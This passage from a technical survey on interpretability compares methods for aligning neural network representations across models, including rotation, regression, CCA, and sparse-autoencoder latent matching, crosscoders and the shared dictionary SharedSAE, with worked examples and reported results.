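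The problem shrinks slowly as the number of inputs grows. Even when the target is pure noise, a regression on N neurons and n inputs explains about N/n of its variance, which is 19% for 768 neurons and 4,000 inputs. Rotations also fit noise, but less closely. If Y_a and Y_b are large square tables of random numbers of the same overall size, the best rotation leaves a squared residual of about half the variance of Y_b, while the best linear map leaves no residual. A fair comparison between maps therefore has to test them on inputs that were not used to fit them.

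### When correlation beats rotation

Achara and colleagues compared GPA in this way with generalised CCA (GCCA), which extends CCA to several models. They tested both methods on retrieval across models. For TED-MULTI, a data set of translated sentences from TED talks, they used a separate encoder for each language. For Flickr30k, a data set of captioned photographs, they aligned five image encoders and five text encoders.

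| Data | GPA | GCCA | GPA with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-MULTI, 3 languages | 0.572 | 0.628 | 0.637 |
| TED-MULTI, 5 languages | 0.474 | 0.531 | 0.553 |
| TED-MULTI, 10 languages | 0.433 | 0.487 | 0.503 |
| Flickr30k | 0.601 | 0.626 | 0.640 |

The figures are the share of items for which the right match ranked first. GCCA beat GPA in every row, and also at recognising pedestrians across cameras in the Market-1501 collection. GCCA ranked the right person first in 15.4% of cases there, compared with 17.8% for the corrected version of GPA. On Flickr8k, which has written and spoken captions, the corresponding figures were 52.1% and 55.0%.

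The correction starts from the ordinary GPA solution. Achara and colleagues scale every rotated vector u to length 1 and average the vectors for the same item across models, which gives a consensus direction c. They then train a small neural network T, shared by all the models, to minimise

(1 − cos(T(u), c)) + λ max(0, 1 − cos(T(u), u) − τ).

The first term moves each vector towards the consensus for its item. The second penalises a vector for moving more than a tolerance τ from its GPA position. At test time, T has to work on new items, whose consensus was not available during training.

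T is the same for every model, so it cannot correct each one separately. It seems to work mainly by damping directions on which the models disagree. On TED-MULTI, 95% of the variance in the shared space took up 518 directions before the correction and 321 after. The vectors also became more alike in general. On Flickr30k, the average cosine between matching items rose from 0.287 to 0.486, but retrieval rose only from 60.1% to 64.0%, so much of the added similarity did not help to tell items apart.

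The correction raised the clustering score, which GPA had left at 0.198, by changing distances within each model. The uncorrected space is therefore better for studying a model's own geometry. The correction also needs a reliable consensus. In the earlier test with edge drawings and only two image models, it lowered accuracy from 0.719 to 0.643 when half the images were drawings, and from 0.670 to 0.568 when three quarters were.

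### When rotation beats regression

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, got an apparently opposite result. They used small language models from the Goldfish family, each trained on a single language, and aligned all 36 pairs among nine languages. For each pair, they fitted the maps on 80% of about 5,000 translated sentences and tested them on the other 20%. The activations had 768 dimensions. The table gives results for the final layer.

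| Map | Right translation first, among test sentences | Right translation first, among all sentences | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 |
| Affine map | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 |

When the candidates included all the sentences, the rotation retrieved more translations than the affine map for all 36 pairs, although the affine map always had the lower error. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the looser maps reduce the error by stretching some axes more than others, which distorts the angles that cosine retrieval depends on.

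A lower error need not mean a better match. Suppose the French model has a direction with variance v that is unrelated to anything in the English model. Regression predicts the average there, so its mean squared error is v. A rotation has to put some English variation in that direction, and if this also has variance v, the two variances add to give an error of 2v. Regression's error is half as large, but its prediction in that direction contains no information about which sentence is which. Even a single scale factor applied after the rotation would remove part of the difference, while leaving every cosine unchanged.

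That accounts for the error but not for the affine map's lower retrieval, which may be partly due to overfitting. The affine map has 590,592 free parameters, about twice as many as a rotation, and Zhou and colleagues estimated it from about 4,000 sentences, with a penalty on large weights. When they added the training sentences to the candidates, retrieval fell by 15 points for the affine map and 11 for the rotation. One would expect this if the affine map pulled new sentences towards those it was fitted on, though a larger pool of candidates makes the task harder for any map.

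They also tested whether the German model could use rotated activations from the English model. They took the English model's activations for one country's name, rotated them, and inserted them into the German model in place of its activations for another country. In 85% of cases, this made the German model more likely to answer with the first country's capital. The figure was 98% when the inserted activations came from the German model itself, and about 50% for random activations with the same mean and covariance. The test is lenient, because the capital only has to become more likely, not become the model's answer. The affine map tended to raise the probability of both capitals, and often raised that of the wrong one more. Rotation therefore seems to transfer information that the second model can use, at least for simple facts.

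### Why both results can hold

TED-MULTI also uses translated sentences and encoders trained on separate languages, so the kind of data doesn't explain the disagreement. But GCCA and regression weight directions differently. Regression predicts one model's activations in their original units, so high-variance directions dominate and directions that are hard to predict shrink. GCCA whitens both sets of activations, then favours the directions that are most correlated between the models. A low-variance direction can therefore still help to distinguish two similar sentences, provided it is correlated between the models.

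Zhou and colleagues did not test CCA, and Achara and colleagues did not test regression. Both sets of results are consistent with CCA doing best at retrieval, rotation next and regression worst, but no study covered here has shown this order on a single data set. The scores can't be compared across the two studies because they used different models and different numbers of candidates. One experiment testing all three methods on the same sentences would check the order.

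### Telling model families apart

Retrieval tests how well a map finds agreement. A map can also be tested on whether it gives lower scores to models that we have reason to think are different. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 image models, all trained on ImageNet, and grouped them into families by architecture and training method. For each similarity measure they computed d′, which is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. A higher d′ means the measure separates the families more clearly.

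| Measure | Maps it allows | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | pairing of neurons, with shared partners | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | rotation or reflection | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | any linear map | 2.09 |
| CCA, weighted by contribution to the activations | any linear map on each side | 1.55 |
| CCA on the leading principal components | any linear map on each side | 1.02 |

Separation fell steadily as the maps became looser. CKA, which fits no map, scored higher than all of these, at 3.91. Wu and colleagues found a similar order in brain scans when they tried to separate regions of the visual cortex across four people. They left out both CCA measures there because the number of measured points in the brain was large compared with the 1,000 images, which inflated the scores through accidental fits.

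A high d′ doesn't make soft matching the most accurate way to compare models. Families may share most of their linearly readable information but arrange it differently, in which case similar scores from linear prediction would be correct. The comparison does show that a good linear fit is weaker evidence that two models are alike in detail, since models from different families often have one too.

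### When theory predicts a linear map

In one large class of models, which includes most language models, the probability of an output w given an input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(w)), where f(x) is the model's final representation of the input and g(w) is a vector for the output. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that if two such models give the same probabilities, a linear map relates their representations.

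The proof compares the probabilities of two outputs. For any reference output w₀,

log p(w|x) − log p(w₀|x) = f(x)·(g(w) − g(w₀)).

If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities, the right-hand side must be the same for both. Take as many outputs w as the representation has dimensions, and make the differences g(w) − g(w₀) the columns of a matrix L. Then f(x)L = f′(x)L′ for every input, so

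f(x) = f′(x)L′L⁻¹,

provided L is invertible. This requires the output vectors to span the whole space. A language model with about 50,000 possible tokens and a representation of around a thousand dimensions has plenty of outputs to choose from.

The proof does not show that L′L⁻¹ is a rotation. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) stretches the hidden representation of a handwritten-digit classifier and undoes the stretch in the final layer. The predictions stay the same, but the cosines between the inputs' hidden representations change. Two models could therefore make identical predictions even if the same two features are 90° apart in one and 60° apart in the other.

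Real models make similar but not identical predictions, so the theorem does not automatically apply to them. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* constructs pairs of models whose predictions are as close as one likes by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but whose representations are far from linearly related. Both models give the right answer a probability close to 1. For a photograph of a cat, changing the probability of "truck" from one in a million to one in a billion hardly affects the KL divergence, but it changes the logarithm in the proof by 6.9, so the representation has to change too. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar effect, with good accuracy but dissimilar representations.

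*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restores the guarantee with a different measure of closeness, the average squared difference between the models' logits, which are the scores f(x)·g(w) before they become probabilities. The paper proves that if this distance is small relative to the variation of the logits in their weakest direction, the average canonical correlation between the representations is close to 1. The logit distance is in turn at most the KL divergence times 4(ln τ)²/τ, where τ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any output. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000 and the factor is at least 23 million, so this bound is useless in practice for language models.

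These results apply only to the final representation, but researchers often want to align middle layers. The results also hold only if both models have the same outputs and the same number of dimensions.

Some training methods restrict the linear map to a rotation. If both representations are whitened and a matrix M maps one onto the other, then MᵀM is the identity. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, apply this to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn to give similar vectors to two related observations. They prove that whitened JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data, such as images and text, agree up to a rotation if the related observations link the same states of the world in both cases and training has only one best solution up to rotation.

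The last condition is the weak point. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, shows that it fails if every training pair consists of two observations of the same scene and each observation fully determines the scene. Suppose there are three equally common scenes and the representation has one dimension. One encoder could assign the scenes 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both are perfect solutions, because their values have mean 0 and variance 1 and are identical for two views of the same scene. Yet the two encoders' values are uncorrelated, and flipping the sign of one set doesn't align them. The theorem therefore needs pairs that link different but related scenes. It also doesn't directly cover Balestriero and LeCun's own experiments with captions, because a caption describes only part of a photograph.

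### Looser maps and unknown partners

So far, every map in this section was fitted to known pairs. Without known pairs, a more flexible map can fit more wrong matchings. In the earlier example of three points and a copy turned by 90°, the six possible pairings had squared residuals from 0 to 5.58 after the best rotation or reflection. If we allow any linear map, all six have a residual of 0. A linear map can send the first two points anywhere, and because both sets are centred, the third point is minus the sum of the other two and so lands on its partner as well.

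A linear map can fit any matching of linearly independent features perfectly, so for 300 such features in 768 dimensions, all 300! matchings fit equally well. This is less of a problem for a dictionary of 24,576 latents, because one linear map can't send that many directions to arbitrary partners. But the best linear map never fits a wrong matching worse than the best rotation does, and it usually fits it better. Allowing any linear map instead of only rotations therefore helps only if it improves the fit of the true matching more than the fit of wrong ones.

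For whole activation spaces, whitening can remove some of the distortion before matching. It needs only each model's own mean and covariance, so it works on unpaired data, and it turns an unknown linear map into an unknown rotation. But it also erases the differences in variance between directions, which are a useful clue to the rotation. Balestriero and LeCun point out that means and covariances can't identify the rotation between two whitened representations, since every rotation of a whitened representation is also whitened. The alignment must then rely on finer structure, such as clusters. The data-surface distances that Syrota and colleagues use avoid this trade-off for whole spaces, but not for a list of separate features.

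A small neural network is even riskier, because it can learn to send almost any list of distinct points to any other. It is safer to find the matching under a rotation first, then fit a more flexible map only to the pairs that seem reliable. The rotation also helps check those pairs. Given 768 proposed pairs of linearly independent directions in 768 dimensions, a linear map fits perfectly even if the pairs are wrong, whereas a rotation fits perfectly only if the lengths and all 294,528 inner products between different features agree.

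## Features that are split, absorbed or missing

To judge whether a proposed pair of latents is reliable, one first has to decide what makes two latents the same feature. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* compares three answers, each with a score that equals 1 for a perfect match:

- Decoder similarity is the cosine between the two decoder directions.
- Activation similarity is high if the latents are active on the same inputs. It is the average product of their activations, divided by the square root of the product of their average squared activations. This is a correlation without the step of subtracting the means.
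- Effect similarity compares how the network's output changes when one removes each latent's contribution.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation exactly. Suppose all activations lie along one direction g, with strength z varying from below 2 to above it. Two latents both have decoder direction g and take the value z when active, but one is active only when z is at most 2 and the other only when z is larger. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they are never active together.

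For the opposite case, suppose every activation is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. Two latents that both have activation z, one with direction g₁ and the other with g₂, again reconstruct everything. Their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0.

Effect similarity can differ from both activation similarity and decoder similarity. If the rest of the network is linear, it equals the activation similarity times the cosine between the two decoder directions after the later layers have transformed them. For example, the decoder directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the later layers depend only on the second coordinate, the two latents push the output in opposite directions.

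The choice also depends on what a researcher can measure. Decoder directions are directly comparable only if both SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model. Comparing them across models requires first fitting a rotation or some other map. Activations are comparable if both models receive the same text, and effects are comparable if the models have the same possible outputs.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

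A broad latent in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower latents in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example where a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into one latent for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters.

Splitting lowers activation similarity by a predictable amount. Call a latent's average squared activation its energy, and suppose a parent latent with energy m splits into children that each copy it on some inputs and are silent on the rest. If one child has energy m₁, the average product of its activation and the parent's is also m₁, so their similarity is

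m₁/√(m·m₁) = √(m₁/m).

A latent that splits into two equal halves has a similarity of 0.71 with each, and one that splits into quarters has a similarity of 0.5 with each. A cut-off of 0.7 would barely accept the halves and reject all four quarters, even though the quarters together reproduce the original latent exactly. Whatever the cut-off, one-to-one matching can pair the original latent with only one of its parts.

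Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists but doesn't activate on some inputs that have its feature. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "lion" in perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 on the word "lion". In an SAE with one latent for each feature, the activations on that word sum to 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of the activations, so training favours the combined latent, and the "starts with L" latent doesn't activate on "lion".

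If this SAE is compared with one that kept the features apart, the two "lion" latents have an activation similarity of 1 but a decoder similarity of 0.71. The two "starts with L" latents have identical decoder directions, and if "lion" accounts for 10% of the "starts with L" feature's energy, their activation similarity is √0.9, or about 0.95. Either measure would suggest that "starts with L" has a good match, but the label would be wrong for "lion".

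Leask and colleagues also describe composition, in which a larger SAE combines features instead of dividing them. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, two of which are active for any coloured shape. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. If all nine combinations are equally common and equally strong, "blue square" has an activation similarity of 0.58 with both "blue" and "square".

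To look for compositions in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four out of 2,304 simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

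"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. It leaves open whether such a set exists. Two dictionaries of different sizes may therefore have no correct one-to-one correspondence, even if they describe the same model.

### How many latents recur

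Dictionaries of the same size also differ in their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They matched latents by linear assignment, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

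*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data instead, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. The table also includes results from *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* for five small SAEs trained on a toy language model, TinyStories-1M.

| SAEs compared | What counts as a match | Share of latents matched |
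|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two seeds | same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, two seeds | the same | 30% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5 million and 500 million tokens | strict one-to-one match | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 50 million and 500 million tokens | strict one-to-one match | 29% |
| TinyStories-1M, two seeds | nearest latent has decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | 1% |
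| TinyStories-1M, two seeds | nearest latent has activation similarity of at least 0.7 | 29–31% |

The last two rows describe the same SAEs, so the choice of measure alone can change the result from almost none to nearly a third. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because these SAEs have 64 latents, 16 of which are active at a time, and two unrelated latents that are each active a quarter of the time already have an activation similarity of about 0.25.

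Some of the mismatch comes from too little training. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but their latents were still almost entirely different. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the latents have converged. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

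However, more data may not be enough to make SAEs learn the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it, provided that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same features. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for language models. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between SAEs to the many local optima of SAE training.

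Many of the unmatched latents have a clear meaning. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. On average, though, latents that recurred in more SAEs were easier to interpret.

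Ghosh and colleagues describe a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that may reconcile these results. Latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction, and they lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. Two SAEs may therefore learn the same plane in activation space but different directions within it. In that case, comparing whole subspaces would reveal a match that no pairing of individual latents would.

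Paulo and Belrose also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. A good match between two of these SAEs may partly reflect their shared starting point.

### Latents in different models

Across models, differences between SAEs come on top of any differences between the networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, separated the two by including comparisons in which less had changed. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on every layer of Pythia-160M and of a Mamba model of similar size, and ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any latent in the other set of SAEs:

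| Pythia SAEs compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| new SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the gap between the average and 1 is present even when the model stays the same. Training a new Pythia model lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. The Mamba figure may be slightly too high, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates. Several Pythia latents may also share the same partner.

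More than 30% of Pythia latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. These were mostly simple latents that responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Latents for more complex themes typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because both latents in a pair responded to the theme but to different degrees on particular examples. Researchers usually care more about the complex features, and the average correlation makes these look easier to match than they are.

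Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents by their activations and then compared the geometry of the paired decoder directions. They matched each latent to the one with the most correlated activations, then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or other tokens without a clear concept, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs that shared a partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

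In a comparison of one middle layer from Gemma-2-2B with one from Gemma-2-9B, the remaining pairs scored 0.70 on a version of CCA, and random pairings scored 0.009. A linear map therefore clearly relates the directions. A second score, which compares the distances between features within each model, was 0.195. A rotation would preserve those distances, so the low score suggests that Procrustes alignment may work poorly here. It isn't conclusive, because small errors easily change the order of nearly equal distances.

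These scores cover a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues leave open whether the rest failed to match because the models differ or because the SAEs missed something.

### Sharing a latent among several partners

One-to-one matching can't represent splitting, but a transport plan can. Ordinary soft matching gives every latent the same weight, so a parent has no more weight to share out than any one of its children. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* instead gives each latent a weight, or mass, equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy. The entry Pⱼₖ of the plan is the mass that latent j in one dictionary sends to latent k in the other. Each row must sum to the weight aⱼ of its latent and each column to the weight bₖ. Among all such plans, the method chooses one that makes

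Σ Pⱼₖ · 2(1 − sⱼₖ)

small, where sⱼₖ is the activation similarity. A second term spreads the mass out slightly, which makes the plan easier to compute and less sensitive to small errors.

Suppose no other latents affect the plan. If a parent latent splits into children with 70% and 30% of its energy, the plan sends them 70% and 30% of the parent's mass. Likewise, if a general latent loses a share of its energy to an absorbing latent, the plan sends the same share of its mass there. In a full dictionary, all latents affect the plan, so the shares of mass only approximate the shares of energy.

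Dividing Pⱼₖ by aⱼ gives the share of latent j's mass that goes to latent k, and dividing it by bₖ gives the share of latent k's mass that comes from latent j. These shares can differ a lot. In the TinyStories experiment, two latents from different seeds responded most strongly to words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's mass.

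The second latent must have had about 1.8 times the weight of the first, so the first could fill at most about 55% of it. The second may cover additional words, or it may respond to the same words more strongly. We can't tell which from the plan alone, because overall strength affects the weights but not activation similarity.

The total cost is a sum over latents, so it can be broken down to show where two dictionaries disagree. The paper did this for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model, with two dictionary sizes each and five seeds per size. Between 2 and 16 latents, often active on punctuation and common words, together held half of the energy and accounted for 16–29% of the cost. The weakest latents, which held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40%.

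That fits the finding that unstable latents carry little signal, though the smoothing term inflates the cost by an unknown amount. When the method compared a Pythia SAE with itself, only 28–29% of the mass went from latents to their own copies, compared with 73–81% for the other two models.

The plan also depends on the text. Of the 120 chosen shares in the small TinyStories model, 91 differed significantly between stories about animals and stories about families, even though the SAEs were the same. Researchers who claim that two latents correspond should therefore say which text they used.

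### How forced matching invents pairs

Linear assignment must match every latent, and the transport plan above must move all of each latent's mass. If latents about mathematics hold 10% of the energy in one dictionary and 4% in the other, at least 6% of the total mass has to go to latents about something else.

A forced pair can also break up a correct one. Suppose P and P′ are the same feature in two dictionaries, while Q and R have no counterparts:

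| Similarity | P′ | R |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Pairing P with P′ forces Q to pair with R, for a total similarity of 0.9. Pairing P with R and Q with P′ gives 1.1, so linear assignment chooses these two wrong pairs over the right one. If it could leave Q and R unmatched, it would pair P with P′.

False pairs distort any rotation fitted to them. For example, two spaces that are already aligned might have four pairs of unit-length features in a plane, of which three coincide and the fourth is a false pair whose members are 90° apart. The best rotation by an angle θ maximises 3 cos θ + sin θ, which gives tan θ = ⅓, so the false pair moves the three correct features θ ≈ 18° away from their counterparts.

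In a large dictionary, the errors from random false pairs mostly cancel out. Suppose half of 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions have exact counterparts and the other half are paired at random. The fitted rotation would then be off by about 10°, according to a rough calculation that assumes random directions, and most features would still be closest to their true partners. But with only a few hundred nearly perpendicular features, almost any matching fits well, so a low residual is not evidence that the matching is correct.

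Nor are the false pairs random when one alternates between matching and rotation, because each new matching tends to confirm the current rotation.

### Leaving some units out

*Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* relaxes the matching so that only a share s of the total mass has to move. Each unit may send or receive less than its full weight, and units that exchange almost nothing count as unmatched. Adding dummy units to absorb the unmatched mass lets an ordinary transport algorithm compute the matching.

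Choosing s is difficult. The method solves the problem for a range of values of s and plots the matching error against the share of units left out. If some units have no counterparts, the error should fall steeply as they drop out and then level off. The method picks the value of s where the curve bends most sharply.

This worked well in a simulation with 100 matching neurons in each of two networks, plus 20 neurons of pure noise in one and 90 in the other. The method left out 47% of the mass, which is the share of noise neurons in the larger network (90 of 190).

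A second simulation compared two candidate networks with a reference network of 100 neurons. Candidate A had counterparts for all 100 reference neurons, plus 60 noise neurons. Candidate B had 100 neurons, of which only 80 had counterparts in the reference network. Ordinary soft matching scored B higher than A (0.415 vs. 0.339), while partial matching scored A higher than B (0.715 vs. 0.645). Partial matching gives the better ranking if the extra neurons are noise. If they were real features that the reference network lacks, a lower score for A could be fair.

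The fMRI test used voxels, small volumes of brain tissue, in place of neurons. It pooled the voxels of two visual areas in one person, matched them to the same two areas in another person by their responses to photographs, and counted how many matched voxels landed in the right area. These are four of the 15 pairs of areas:

| Areas | Ordinary soft matching | Partial matching | Share of voxels kept | Unreliable voxels removed first |
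|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2d and V3v | 0.833 | 0.971 | 42% | 0.863 |
| V1d and V2v | 0.881 | 0.971 | 71% | 0.906 |
| V1v and V3d | 0.882 | 0.890 | 98% | 0.913 |
| V3v and V3d | 0.814 | 0.822 | 99% | 0.852 |

Partial matching beat ordinary soft matching for all 15 pairs. The four largest gains came from the four pairs where it left out the most voxels, between 24% and 58%. The last column shows a simpler method, which drops voxels whose responses vary too much across repeats of the same photograph and then matches the rest. It did better than partial matching for eight of the 15 pairs.

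The rule for choosing s may be the cause. It kept 99% of the voxels for seven pairs. According to the paper, a choice near either end of the range is a common sign that the curve has no real bend, so users should look at the curve before trusting the result.

The test on artificial networks compared two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from different seeds. Images generated to excite each unit most strongly looked nearly identical for both units of a pair in the best-matched 10%, but quite different in the worst-matched 10%. Randomly rotating one network's axes lowered the score at every value of s, so the best-matched units seem to share individual axes. Dropping units by partial matching gave almost the same alignment as a much slower method that repeats the whole matching for every unit it might remove.

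Scores at different values of s aren't directly comparable, since dropping the worst pairs tends to raise the average even for unrelated networks. A partial matching score is only informative alongside the share it covers.

None of these tests used SAE latents, where splitting would cause problems. With equal weights and dictionaries of equal size, a parent can fully match only one of its four children, so the other three may appear to have no counterpart. Energy weights would help, because they give the parent as much mass as its children have together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* describes an unbalanced plan that keeps the energy weights but penalizes unmatched mass instead of forbidding it. The paper proves a limit on how much errors in the similarities can change such a plan, but its experiments use only complete matchings. A researcher would also have to choose the size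 of the penalty, which is no easier than choosing s.

### Missing from the network or from the dictionary

A latent without a counterpart may represent a feature that the other network lacks, or one that the other SAE failed to find. If both SAEs are trained on the same network, any mismatch must come from the SAEs, so this setup is useful for testing methods.

Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. The larger one had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller one had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. They measured the reconstruction error of both SAEs on inputs where this latent was active and where it was not:

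| SAE | Latent inactive | Latent active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both SAEs have higher error on inputs with "make sure", but the smaller one's error rises twice as much. It evidently misses something that the network represents on those inputs. The pattern was similar on average across all 657 latents in the larger SAE that have no close counterpart in the smaller one.

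Adding latents from the larger SAE directly to the smaller one tended to reduce the error when those latents had no close counterpart there, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. The error tended to increase when they did have a close counterpart, because the smaller SAE then had the same feature twice.

One can't simply move a latent from one network to another, because their spaces differ. Wang and colleagues' comparison suggests that it is more useful to check whether a second SAE on network a recovers the latent. If it doesn't, the latent's absence from network b's SAE is not evidence about network b. Only latents that recur across several SAEs on network a and appear in none of several SAEs on network b are good candidates for a real difference.

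Even then, it may take many SAEs to find a particular feature. If each SAE on network b had a 10% chance of finding it, nine independent SAEs would all miss it 39% of the time.

A researcher can also skip network b's dictionary and use linear regression to predict the latent's activation from network b's activations on the same inputs. If the prediction fails on new inputs despite plenty of data, network b doesn't represent the property in a linearly readable form. If it succeeds, the information is there, but network b may have no single feature for it. For example, a regression could predict "starts with L" perfectly from a network that has separate features for "lion", "lamp" and every other word starting with L. Another option is to train one dictionary on both networks, which removes the need to match latents afterwards.

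## Learning one feature dictionary for several models

If several networks share one dictionary from the start, latent 17 is the same latent in all of them and there is nothing left to match. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that reads and reconstructs several sets of activations at once. For the activations y_a and y_b of two networks on the same input, it computes

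f = σ(y_aE_a + y_bE_b + b), ŷ_a = fD_a + c_a, ŷ_b = fD_b + c_b.

A crosscoder uses the same latent activations f for both networks. Row i of D_a and row i of D_b give latent i's direction in each network, so two directions belong to the same feature if they are active on the same inputs. The geometry of D_a doesn't have to match that of D_b, so a crosscoder can pair features even when no rotation maps one network's directions onto the other's, and the networks can differ in width.

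A crosscoder needs the activations of every network to compute f. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removes this requirement for image models by giving each model its own encoder. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model computes a code from that model's activations, and each decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from the code. *SPARC* (2025) extends shared dictionaries to different kinds of data, such as images and text, and makes all the models use the same latents on each input.

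### How SharedSAE works

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, adapted these ideas to four language models from different organisations: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, each with between one and two billion parameters. Their dictionary has 32,768 latents and describes the residual stream about 85% of the way through each model. Training works as follows:

1. Align the text. One model may treat "1989" as a single token and another may split it into "198" and "9". Extend a window in each model until all the windows cover the same text, and record each model's activations at the last token.
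2. Pass each model's activations through its own encoder, which gives an activation for every latent.
3. Scale each model's list of latent activations to length 1, add the four lists, and keep the 128 latents with the largest sums. All four models use these latents, but each keeps its own activation values.
4. Reconstruct each model's activations with its own decoder, first from its own latent values and then from those of each other model, rescaled to the right magnitude. Penalise both kinds of error.
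5. In a random half of the training steps, let a single model choose the 128 latents in step 3.

The scaling in step 3 prevents one model's values from determining the whole selection. Suppose three latents have the values 300, 400 and 0 in model a and 0, 3 and 4 in model b, and we keep two. The raw sums are 300, 403 and 4, so we keep the first two latents, which have the largest values in model a. After scaling, the lists are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), the sums are 0.6, 1.4 and 0.8, and we keep the second and third latents. In a trial without scaling, Gemma-3 supplied 93% of the total.

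Step 5 prepares the dictionary for the ordinary case where a researcher runs only one model. In short training runs, adding this step raised the share of variance the dictionary explained in Gemma-3 running alone from 16% to 73%.

After full training, Ognev and colleagues ran each model alone on new text. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of what a separate SAE for each model explained. The median correlation between a latent's activations in different models was 0.785, compared with 0.43 for separate SAEs, even when each latent was paired with its best match. Two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds reached 0.77.

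To add a new model later, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder and a decoder for that model. They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn and adding it afterwards. On average, the added model kept 97.9% of the explained variance that its own separate SAE achieved, and its correlations with the other models were as high as if it had been included from the start. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different form of attention in three quarters of its blocks, kept 97.2%. The descriptions that researchers have already written for the latents then apply to the new model too.

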